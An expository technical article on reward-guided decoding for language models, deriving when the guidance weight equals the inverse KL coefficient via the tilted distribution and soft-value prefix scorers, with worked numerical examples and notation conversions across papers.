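# Guidance weight as the inverse KL coefficient in reward-guided decoding

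## Language models, rewards and guided decoding

Reward-guided decoding methods steer a language model as it generates text, without changing the model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a separate function scores the candidates. The decoder multiplies each score by the guidance weight, λ, and adds the result to the candidate's log-probability before picking a token.

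The guidance weight λ resembles 1/β, where β is the KL coefficient, the penalty in reward for each unit by which the steered model diverges from the original. The best tradeoff between reward and this penalty is the tilted distribution, which multiplies the original probability of every whole response by exp(reward/β) and renormalizes. The guided decoder also multiplies by an exponential, exp(λ × score), but it does so one token at a time, using scores for unfinished responses, so it isn't obvious that λ equals 1/β. If it does, setting λ to 4 penalizes each unit of divergence by a quarter of a unit of reward. Otherwise, λ only controls how strongly the decoder steers the model.

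### From next-token probabilities to whole responses

A language model builds the probability of a response out of next-token probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to y_T,

π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) × π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_ref(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

where π_ref is the base model, the frozen model that the decoder steers. Each factor depends on everything before it. The last token is a special end marker, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, write out as a factor of its own. Without it there would be no difference between the finished response "slow" and the beginning of "slow but friendly". If the base model gives "slow" probability 0.6 as the first token, and then gives the end marker 0.5, the one-word response has probability 0.3. In practice software works with logarithms, which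 turn the product into a sum. The sample code of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looks up the log-probability of each generated token and adds them.

The next-token probabilities come from logits. At each position the network outputs one real number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. For example, logits of 2.00, 1.31 and 0.21 give probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it cancels in the division. A decoder can therefore add its scores to either the logits or the log-probabilities and get the same result, since the two differ only by a constant at each step.

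### Rewards, and scores for unfinished text

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number rating the response. Lambert describes the usual method, in which developers add a small linear layer to a language model to turn its internal state at the final token into a single score, r. They then fit the scores to human comparisons, modeling the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If A scores 1 higher than B, this probability is 73%. Because the formula uses only differences, the reward has no natural zero, and a model that adds 5 to every score fits the comparisons equally well.

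Other rewards use different scales. For example, in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) trained a small model to score an attribute such as positive sentiment from 0 to 1. Wu's (2025) survey, *Sailing by the Stars*, counts rule-based checks as reward models in a broad sense. It also distinguishes outcome reward models, which evaluate a finished output, from process reward models, which evaluate intermediate reasoning steps.

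An outcome reward scores only finished responses, but guided decoding needs a score at each token. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) makes this explicit by setting the reward to zero at every token until the end marker, which receives the whole reward. A decoder choosing the fifth token of two hundred therefore needs a prefix scorer, which is any function that scores an unfinished response so that candidate next tokens can be compared.

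There are several ways to build a prefix scorer. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model to the partial text. Deng and Raffel train theirs to predict the final label from every prefix, giving later prefixes more weight. Mudgal and colleagues estimate the expected reward if the base model completes the response from that point. None of these is in general the soft value, the prefix scorer that makes token-level guidance exact. All three fit the same decoding formula, so the formula alone does not show which one is in use.

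### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a steered model π has moved from the base model:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The KL divergence of the steered model from the base model is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the steered and base models assign to a response, taken over responses that the steered model produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

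Suppose a base model has only two possible responses, one polite and one rude, each with probability 0.5, and steering changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the steered model from the base model is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. If steering made the model always polite, the divergence would be log 2, about 0.693 nats. If the base model had been polite only one time in a hundred, it would be log 100, about 4.6 nats. The divergence is large when the steered model puts a lot of probability where the base model puts little. It is also not symmetric, since averaging under the base model instead of the steered model gives 0.511 nats for the change from 0.5 to 0.9.

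Nobody can sum over all possible responses of a real language model. What helps is the chain rule:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = expected value, over responses from π, of Σ_t KL( π(next token | x, y₁…y_t−1) ‖ π_ref(next token | x, y₁…y_t−1) )

The KL divergence between whole responses is the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token. By the product formula, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response is a sum of log-ratios, one per token. Averaging each log-ratio over its next token gives the KL divergence at that token. The prefixes in the expectation must come from the steered model, because the divergence is an average over that model's responses.

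The rule also helps measure the divergence. Amini and colleagues sample responses from a tuned model, compute the exact divergence over the vocabulary at each position, and add the results. For a version of GPT-2 that they tuned to write positive film reviews, the total was 6.76. The standard deviation of a one-sample estimate was 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the cruder method of using only the log-ratios of the sampled tokens.

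### The guided-decoding rule

Write h for the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, v for a candidate next token, and s(h, v) for the prefix scorer's verdict on the text with v appended. The general rule, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give as the common form of token-level methods, is

π_λ(v | h) = π_ref(v | h) × exp(λ × s(h, v)) / Z(h)

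where Z(h) is the sum of the numerator over all candidates, so that the probabilities at this step add up to one. Taking logs gives the additive version, log π_ref(v | h) + λ × s(h, v), followed by a softmax.

Suppose the text so far is "The service was", the scorer rewards positive sentiment, and three tokens are in the running.

| Next token | Base probability | Score | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 4 |
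|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.60 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| superb | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

At λ = 1 the multipliers are 1, 1.65 and 2.72. Multiplying the base probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.49 and 0.27, and dividing by their total of 1.37 gives the fourth column. At λ = 4 the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and the total is 8.28. The expected score rises from 0.25 under the base model to 0.38 at λ = 1 and 0.79 at λ = 4. The divergence at this step is 0.07 nats at λ = 1 and 1.06 nats at λ = 4. Raising λ from 1 to 4 therefore gives roughly four times the gain in score over the base model, with about sixteen times the divergence.

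Since λ × s is added to a log-probability, λ has units of nats per unit of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing λ by ten therefore leaves the steered model unchanged. This partly explains why published weights differ so much. Deng and Raffel use weights from 10 to 300 in one experiment, with rewards between 0 and 1, while Khanov and colleagues settle on 1.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, with an unbounded reward model, so comparing the weights directly would be meaningless. The KL coefficient β has units of reward per nat, so 1/β at least has the right units to be λ.

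The notation in this literature is easy to misread. Deng and Raffel call the guidance weight β, so a large β in their paper means strong steering, whereas a large KL coefficient means weak steering. Khanov and colleagues call the guidance weight w, as do Chittepu and colleagues, who use λ for the penalty on harmful content. Mudgal and colleagues use λ for the guidance weight.

Reading λ as 1/β is a claim about probabilities, so it applies to decoders that sample from the distribution in the formula, and some don't. The greedy version of Khanov and colleagues' method takes the candidate with the highest total. In the example above, it would still choose "slow" at λ = 1, as an unguided greedy decoder would. "Fine" overtakes "slow" once λ passes about 1.39. Another greedy method, *SyRuP* (2026), aims to make models follow their system prompt (the standing instructions an operator supplies).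 It adds two weighted terms to the logit, a learned reward and a measure of how much the system prompt shifts the base model's preferences. With both weights at zero, it reduces to greedy decoding from the base model.

Scoring a whole vocabulary at every step would take a lot of computation, so decoders normally consider only the most likely tokens. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) distinguishes scorers that need a separate pass for each candidate from scorers that score all the candidates in one pass. The first kind can still add little computation if the scorer is much smaller than the language model. Deng and Raffel estimate that scoring 20 candidates per step with the smallest GPT-2 adds about 3% to the computation needed to run a 65-billion-parameter model. With the much smaller GPT-2 Large, the same scorer raises total computation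 to 3.4 times the original.

### Why steer while decoding, and why stay close

The main advantage of guided decoding is that it doesn't require retraining the model. Fine-tuning on a reward is expensive, and Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers may have to repeat it for each application, user population or change in safety requirements. The guidance weight is an input to the sampling procedure, so an operator can set it for each request, and setting it to zero restores the base model.

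The reward can also change at generation time. Mudgal and colleagues combined a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness with one for length and shifted the balance between them as the model generated text, using a variant of their method that picks among blocks of several tokens. They also applied scorers trained with one base model to larger models without retraining. On the larger models, the scorers performed about as well as best-of-N, which draws N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

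A high guidance weight overrides the base model's probabilities, which are responsible for most of the text's fluency and relevance. In a detoxification experiment on GPT-2 Large, Deng and Raffel sampled 25 continuations per prompt and recorded the worst toxicity score among them. With 20 candidates per step, raising the weight from 10 to 300 lowered the average of these worst scores from 0.265 to 0.099, but raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger model, from 12.54 to 19.97. Most of the increase in perplexity came at weights above 100. At 100, toxicity had already fallen to 0.148 and perplexity was only 13.7.

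Lambert writes that models optimized too far against a reward can repeat text, switch languages suddenly, and produce readable mathematics that ends in badly wrong answers. Lambert also cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that a fine-tuned model's loss of earlier skills closely tracks its KL divergence from the original (R² = 0.96). This result transfers only loosely to guided decoding, because it concerns models whose weights have changed and averages under the original model, the opposite direction to the KL defined above. Even so, Mudgal and colleagues treat divergence as a proxy for lost capability in guided models, and they compare models only at divergences below 10 nats because they regard models beyond that as visibly overfitted.

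Khanov and colleagues found that as they raised the guidance weight, the average reward rose and then fell. They measured it with the same reward model that guided the decoding, so a mismatch between that model and human preferences can't explain the fall. They guess that a large weight favours short-term reward over the quality of the whole response. That seems plausible, because the reward model was built to judge finished responses but was applied to fragments, although their use of greedy decoding may also have contributed.

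Length also matters because, by the chain rule, the divergence over a whole response is the sum of the expected per-token divergences. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response reaches 10 nats. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves that token-level guidance with weight 1/β has a whole-response divergence of at most TB/β, where T is the maximum length and B the bound on the reward. For scores between 0 and B, this follows because Z(h) is at least 1, so no token's log-ratio can exceed λB, and there are at most T tokens. The ceiling is loose (in the three-token example it would be 4 nats at λ = 4, against an actual 1.06). By the same argument, a single reweighting of whole responses by exp(λ × reward) has a ceiling of λB, which, unlike TB/β, does not depend on length.

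## How a KL penalty leads to exponential reweighting of whole responses

Suppose a developer can choose any probability distribution over responses and wants more reward than the base model earns. Maximizing expected reward alone works badly because the best distribution then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). This collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because variety doesn't increase expected reward.

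The usual remedy is to charge for KL divergence from the base model. For a prompt x, the objective becomes

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses y from the steered model π, and r is the reward. The distribution with the highest J is the tilted distribution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. The reward's multiplier in the exponential is 1/β, so for whole responses λ = 1/β holds exactly.

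### Why the tilted distribution is the best one

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so both terms of J fit inside one average:

J(π) = −β × E_π[ log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

By the definition of π*, the denominator equals Z(x) × π*(y | x). Since Z(x) is the same for every response, it comes out of the average, which leaves

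J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J therefore has a single maximizer, π*, where it equals β log Z(x). This holds for each prompt separately, so averaging J over prompts doesn't change the maximizer for any of them.

The proof also gives the cost of missing the target:

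J(π*) − J(π) = β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Any policy other than the tilted distribution π* scores lower on J by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. The penalty in J measures a different divergence, the one from the base model. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to treat reward maximization at generation time as a sampling problem, since a decoder scores well on J exactly when the distribution of its responses is close to π*. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses reward minus the KL penalty as an evaluation metric for the same reason. The metric ranks methods by their divergence from π*, even though nobody can compute π*.

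A good score on J doesn't necessarily mean a high reward, though. When β is large, the distribution that maximizes J is close to the base model, and *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that an algorithm can do very well on the penalized objective and still fall well short on reward alone.

The derivation assumes that Z(x) is finite, which is true whenever the reward has an upper bound, and that π can be any distribution. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, note that Z(x) is intractable because it sums over every possible sequence (with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 responses of 200 tokens), so developers train a network to approximate the solution. Neither a trained network nor a guided decoder is sure to reach π*.

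### An example with three responses

Suppose a base model has three possible replies to a complaint, and β = 1, so λ = 1.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Base × exp(reward) | Tilted probability | Log-ratio of tilted to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.56 |
| Polite | 0.25 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Warm | 0.05 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 1.44 |

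The products add up to Z = 1.749, and dividing each product by Z gives the tilted probabilities. The expected reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81, with a KL divergence of 0.25 nats. J is therefore 0.56, which matches log Z.

Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives a net reward of 0.56 in every row. If one response had a higher net reward than the others, moving a little probability to it would raise J. At the maximum of J, every response therefore has the same net reward. The reweighting is exponential because log-ratios must then differ by exactly as much as rewards do (or by λ times as much, for a general λ).

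The alternatives all do worse, by the amount that the identity predicts:

- The base model pays no penalty but earns only 0.35, so it falls 0.21 short.
- A model that always gives the warm reply earns 2, but it pays log 20, or 3.00 nats. Its J is −1.00, which is 1.55 short.
- A model that never gives the polite reply, and gives the warm one 41% of the time, earns the same 0.81 as the tilted distribution. It pays 0.75 nats for it instead of 0.25, and falls 0.50 short.

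### Setting a KL budget instead of a price

A developer may prefer to maximize expected reward subject to a limit, KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) explains that this problem is equivalent to the penalized one, with β as the Lagrange multiplier, which is the extra expected reward per nat from raising the limit slightly. To show one direction, suppose the tilted distribution at some β has a KL divergence of exactly K nats. Every other distribution has a lower J. If another distribution also stays within K nats, its penalty is no larger, so its expected reward must be lower.

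In the example, a budget of 0.25 nats corresponds to λ = 1, and another 0.01 nats would add about 0.01 to the expected reward. For other budgets, one can raise λ until the divergence reaches K, since the divergence never falls as λ grows. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives the slope of the divergence with respect to λ, which is λ times the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution. The divergence in the example stays below 3.00 nats, the divergence of a policy that always gives the warm reply, so a budget of 4 nats puts no limit on λ.

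The two versions differ when there are many prompts. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, apply the budget to each prompt separately, so each prompt gets its own weight. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) allows δ nats per token, or mδ nats for a response of m tokens, and also finds an exponentially tilted solution.

A fixed λ instead applies the same penalty per nat of divergence to every prompt and lets the divergence vary. Suppose a second prompt has the same base probabilities as the first, but its three responses have rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.002 nats at λ = 1 and doesn't reach 0.25 until λ = 10. A decoder with one λ for all prompts therefore moves furthest from the base model on prompts where rewards differ most among likely responses.

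Yang and colleagues also prove a converse. If a model stays within the budget and its expected reward is within ε of the best possible, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most λε. Any method that gets nearly the best reward for its divergence therefore samples from nearly the tilted distribution. The guarantee is weaker at large weights, where the same shortfall in reward allows a larger difference in behavior.

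### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(λ × reward) as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the tilted form to information-theory papers from 1966 and 1975. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof of the formula is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior by optimization.

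For exp(λ × reward) to be a probability, the reward can't be positive, and Korbak and colleagues assume it never is. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0 without changing the tilted distribution. Suppose a judge then approves each reply with probability exp(reward), which is 0.14 for curt, 0.37 for polite and 1 for warm. If the base model keeps writing replies, the ones the judge approves are curt, polite and warm with probabilities 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, the same as before.

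This procedure, called rejection sampling, draws from π*. The number of replies it needs depends on the largest ratio of tilted to base probability, as Rohatgi and colleagues note. Here that ratio is 0.21/0.05, so the judge reads about four replies for each one it approves. The ratio can grow exponentially with response length even when no single token's probability more than doubles, which is a good reason to steer token by token instead.

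On this reading, λ is the strength of the evidence. Since exp(λ × reward) is exp(reward) to the power λ, setting λ to 2 amounts to requiring two independent approvals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same point in terms of the penalty, describing a strong KL penalty as producing only a modest update. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) observe in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that, in the limit of very large λ, all the probability goes to the responses with the highest reward.

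A strict rule is a special case of this reweighting. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Responses with curses get a multiplier of 0 and all others get 1, so the permitted responses keep their relative base probabilities. Raising 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so λ has no effect.

Korbak and colleagues value this reading mainly because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of sampling it. The target may reflect the wrong preferences, or the method may fail to sample from it accurately. They concede that the Bayesian view so far offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters. For example, it gives λ = 4 a precise meaning but doesn't explain why someone should choose 4 over 2.

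### Constants, units and comparable weights

Comparing two responses a and b to the same prompt removes Z(x) from the formula:

π*(a | x) / π*(b | x) = π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x) × exp(λ × (r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

The reweighting depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every reward changes nothing, and the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, so it doesn't matter that a learned reward has an arbitrary zero.

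The same fact limits what one can infer in the other direction. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, rearrange the formula to recover the reward from the two models' probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is unknown in practice but is the same for all responses to a prompt. In the example, it is the 0.56 difference between each reward and its log-ratio. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the coefficient in front of log Z(x) in its version of this equation. The error has no consequences because the paper then uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, where the term cancels.

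As in token-level guidance, multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as multiplying λ by c. With rewards of 0, 10 and 20 in the example, λ = 1 would give the warm reply more than 99.9% of the time.

Reward models fitted to human comparisons have a natural unit. If they follow the usual formula, a reward difference of d means the odds of a person preferring the higher-reward response are e^d to 1. At λ = 1, the tilted distribution multiplies the base model's odds between two responses by these odds, and at λ = 4 by their fourth power. The unit still depends on who made the comparisons, because annotators who often disagree produce smaller reward differences than those who rarely do.

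Other rewards have different units, sometimes within one paper. Mudgal and colleagues use log(T/1024) as a reward for a response of T tokens, and a classifier's log-probability as a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness. With the length reward, tilting whole responses multiplies each probability by (T/1024)^λ, so λ = 1 doubles the probability of a 200-token response relative to that of a 100-token one. With the classifier reward, λ = 1 multiplies each probability by the classifier's probability of approval, which is ordinary conditioning on approval. There is no reason to expect λ = 1 to steer equally strongly with both rewards.

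Dividing each reward by its standard deviation over base-model responses makes weights for different reward models comparable, but only roughly, because the tilt also depends on how many rare responses have very high rewards. Comparing at equal KL divergence is safer because KL divergence is not measured in reward units. Yang and colleagues note that researchers commonly plot expected reward against KL when comparing decoding methods.

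Rescaling can't undo a change in the reward's shape, either. If the warm reply's reward were 3 instead of 2, the ranking would stay the same, but the reply's probability at λ = 1 would rise from 0.21 to 0.42. Best-of-N's output probabilities wouldn't change, because it uses only the ranking.

### Converting between papers

Notation conflicts across the wider literature on KL penalties, as it does among guided-decoding papers. A large η means weak steering in *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) but strong steering in the bandit paper on near-optimal regret. Wang and colleagues use λ for the penalty in their introduction and β for the weight afterwards. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) call their weight β "optimization pressure" in *How to post-train on a surrogate*.

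Liu and colleagues need two symbols because they start from a model already tuned with KL coefficient β. Their multiplier λ changes the effective coefficient to β/λ at decoding time, so decoding with λ = 1 targets the tuned model, and decoding with λ = 2 targets a model tuned with half that coefficient.

The last column of the table gives the guidance weight in each paper's own symbols.

| Source | KL penalty as written | Guidance weight |
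|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | β × KL | 1/β |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | β × KL | 1/β |
| Yu and colleagues | β × KL | 1/β |
| Zhou and colleagues | η × KL | 1/η |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | λ × KL | 1/λ |
| Rashid and colleagues | (1/β) × KL | β |
| Aminian and colleagues | (1/β) × KL | β |
| Dandapanthula and colleagues | (1/β) × KL | β |
| *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* | (1/η) × KL | η |
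| Mudgal and colleagues | KL, with λ multiplying the reward term | λ |
| Liu and colleagues | (β/λ) × KL | λ/β |

A setting of β = 0.1 thus means a weight of 10 in Korbak and colleagues' notation and 0.1 in Rashid and colleagues', a hundredfold difference. The quickest way to tell which convention a paper uses is to check whether the symbol multiplies or divides the reward in the solution's exponential.

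## The exact next-token rule and when the guidance weight equals 1/β

For whole responses, λ = 1/β holds exactly. But a decoder picks one token at a time, so to sample from the tilted distribution it needs that distribution's next-token probabilities. The guided-decoding rule gives these probabilities when it uses one particular prefix scorer. With a scorer that ranks candidates differently, λ still sets the strength of the steering but no longer equals 1/β.

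### Next-token probabilities of the tilted distribution

Write h for the prompt plus the tokens so far, and hv for the same text with the token v appended. The probability that π* continues h with v is the total probability of all responses that begin with hv, divided by the total for all responses that begin with h. Both totals contain 1/Z(x) and the base model's probability of reaching h, so these cancel. What remains is

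π*(v | h) = π_ref(v | h) × E_ref[exp(λr) | hv] / E_ref[exp(λr) | h]

where E_ref[… | h] is the average over responses that the base model writes when it continues from h. The rule multiplies each token's base probability by the average of exp(λ × reward) over the completions that could follow that token. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one.

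In the earlier example, the three replies to a complaint have base probabilities of 0.70 (curt), 0.25 (polite) and 0.05 (warm), and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Here the curt reply begins with "Noted" and the other two begin with "Sorry". At λ = 1, the average of exp(reward) is 1 after "Noted" and 5/6 × 2.72 + 1/6 × 7.39 = 3.50 after "Sorry", where one reply in six is warm. Multiplying these averages by the first words' base probabilities, 0.70 and 0.30, gives 0.70 and 1.05, which add up to 1.75, the same Z as before. The probability of "Sorry" therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.60. Applying the rule again after "Sorry" gives the warm reply a probability of 0.35, so its overall probability is 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21, the same as under the tilted distribution.

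The rule is hard to compute because it requires an average over completions. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that computing this average is typically intractable, as is sampling from π* without it. Several papers from 2026 restate the rule to show what simpler decoders leave out. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) separates the part that depends on later tokens and calls it the lookahead term. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, call it the future correction.

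Tan and colleagues use a reward that is the sum of per-token scores. Each score compares a token's probability after a text that introduces excellent reasoning with its probability after a text that introduces wrong reasoning. They prove that weighting each token by its own score alone is exact only at the last token. They also bound the error at a single step. If no token's score exceeds r_max in size and the decoder ignores n future tokens, the total variation distance from the correct next-token distribution is at most tanh(λ × n × r_max). Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event, so it can't exceed 1. With λ × r_max = 0.01 and 200 tokens to come, the bound is 0.96, so it becomes informative only near the end of a response.

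### The soft value, and why the normalizers cancel

The soft value of a prefix is the same average, converted back to units of reward:

V_λ(h) = (1/λ) × log E_ref[exp(λr) | h]

With λ = 1/β, this is β times the log of the expected exp(reward/β) over base-model completions. Substituting it into the next-token rule gives

π*(v | h) = π_ref(v | h) × exp(λ V_λ(hv)) / exp(λ V_λ(h))

This is the guided-decoding rule with the soft value as the prefix scorer. The local normalizer Z(h), which sums π_ref(v | h) × exp(λ V_λ(hv)) over the candidates, equals exp(λ V_λ(h)) because averaging over the next token and then over everything after it is the same as averaging over the whole completion.

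The probability of a full response is the product of its step probabilities. In that product, exp(λ V_λ) for each intermediate prefix appears once in the numerator, from the step that reaches the prefix, and once in the denominator, from the step that leaves it, so these terms cancel. A finished response has nothing left to average over, so its soft value is its reward. The only exponential terms left are exp(λr(y)) in the numerator, from the last step, and exp(λ V_λ(x)) in the denominator, from the first. The latter equals Z(x), so the product is the tilted distribution. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) writes each step as the base probability times the exponential of a difference between two soft values, with no normalizer left over. Its setting includes diffusion models and language models with a maximum output length.

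In the example, the soft value is 0 after "Noted", 1.25 after "Sorry" and 0.56 at the prompt. The value at the prompt is also the maximum of J, the expected reward minus the KL penalty. Similarly, for any prefix h, V_λ(h) is the highest penalized reward that any policy can get from h onward. *PITA* (2025) derives this backward from the end of the response. At the last token, choosing next-token probabilities to maximize reward minus β × KL is the same problem as for whole responses, with tokens in place of responses. The solution is an exponential tilt, and the maximum is the soft value. This maximum becomes the reward for the previous token, and the argument repeats back to the prompt.

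Even on this reading, computing the soft value doesn't require the optimal policy, because the formula above contains only completions from the base model. Zhou and colleagues explain that this simplification depends on the fact that appending a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Reasoner*, call guidance with the soft value impractical on the grounds that computing it requires already having the optimal policy. The difficulty is instead in estimating an average of exponentials accurately at every prefix the decoder might reach. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about training. Fitting a model to the target token by token requires a soft value for every prefix, while fitting it to whole responses requires only the soft value of the prompt.

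### What guided decoding samples with any other scorer

Most prefix scorers are not the soft value. Suppose only that a scorer s equals the reward on finished text. Let h_t be the prompt plus the first t tokens, so that h_0 is the prompt x and h_T is the finished response y. The guided decoder's probability for token t is π_ref(y_t | h_t−1) × exp(λ s(h_t)) / Z(h_t−1). Dividing the numerator and the denominator by exp(λ s(h_t−1)) changes nothing, and leaves

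π_ref(y_t | h_t−1) × exp(λ(s(h_t) − s(h_t−1))) / M_t

M_t = E_ref[ exp(λ(s(h_t) − s(h_t−1))) | h_t−1 ]

M_t is the base model's average, over the next token, of the exponentiated change in score. When the steps are multiplied together, the changes in score add up to r(y) − s(x), so

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(λ(r(y) − s(x))) / (M_1 × M_2 × … × M_T)

The exponent on the final reward is always λ, regardless of how the scorer scores partial responses. Any deviation from the tilted distribution comes from the product of the M_t, each of which equals 1 when the scorer is the soft value.

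The constant s(x) doesn't matter, because raising it also lowers M_1 and the two changes cancel. The decoder therefore samples from π* whenever the product of the M_t is the same for all responses. Comparing the two next-token rules shows that, at every prefix the base model can reach, s must equal the soft value plus a constant that all the candidate tokens share. This is the condition for the guidance weight to be exactly 1/β.

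The terms M_t are well known in the literature on sequential Monte Carlo methods, which generate many responses in parallel and reweight them during generation. M_t is the weight that such a method applies at each step to correct a guided decoder. It appears, for example, in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024). *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) proves a corresponding identity for decoders that multiply the next-token probabilities of several tuned models.

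The identity also gives the decoder's penalized reward. J averages r(y) − β × log(π_λ/π_ref), and with β = 1/λ the rewards cancel, leaving

J(π_λ) = s(x) + β × E[log M_1 + … + log M_T]

where the average is over responses from the guided decoder. In the example, consider a crude scorer that gives 0 to all unfinished text. It doesn't steer the first token, so M_1 = 1. The second term is 1 after "Noted" and 3.50 after "Sorry". Dividing by these gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11 for the curt, polite and warm replies, where the tilted distribution has 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. J is 0.30 × log 3.50 = 0.38, compared with a maximum of 0.56. Because the decoder ignored what could follow "Sorry", it chose that word too rarely, and steering perfectly afterward couldn't make up for it.

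Errors can also go the other way, as a four-response example from Kurennoy and colleagues shows. They combine two models with equal weight, taking the square root of the product of their probabilities. Both models give the first token 0 a probability of 3/8 and the first token 1 a probability of 5/8. After 0, both split the probability evenly between two endings. After 1, one model gives the two endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The combined weight of the endings is 1 after token 0 but 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 after token 1. Since 3/8 × 1 = 5/8 × 0.6, the correct combination starts with each token half the time. A decoder that normalizes at each token picks token 1 five times in eight, because it doesn't account for the later disagreement when it chooses the first token.

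Correcting for the normalizers moves a decoder toward the whole-response formula, which helps only if that formula describes the desired policy. *PoEM* (2026), which combines existing tuned models to predict the outcome of further reinforcement learning, used the product of normalizers to measure the gap between the decoder and the formula. Reweighting 64 responses to each of 16 prompts toward the formula barely changed their reward. In all six settings, the whole-response version was further from the target policy than the ordinary decoder was.

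A scorer can also have every M_t equal to 1 and still be wrong, if it is the exact soft value for some other reward. The decoder then samples correctly from the tilted distribution for that other reward. Rohatgi and colleagues call such scorers consistent and show that their errors, unlike those of scorers in general, don't grow with the length of the response.

### Why the exact scorer changes with the weight

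The soft value has λ inside it, so changing the weight changes the correct scorer too. For small λ, expanding the logarithm gives

V_λ(h) = mean + (λ/2) × variance + (λ²/6) × third central moment + …

where the mean, variance and third moment are those of the final reward over base-model completions of h. After "Sorry" in the example, the mean is 1.17 and the variance is 0.14. At λ = 1, the first two terms give 1.24, and the exact value is 1.25.

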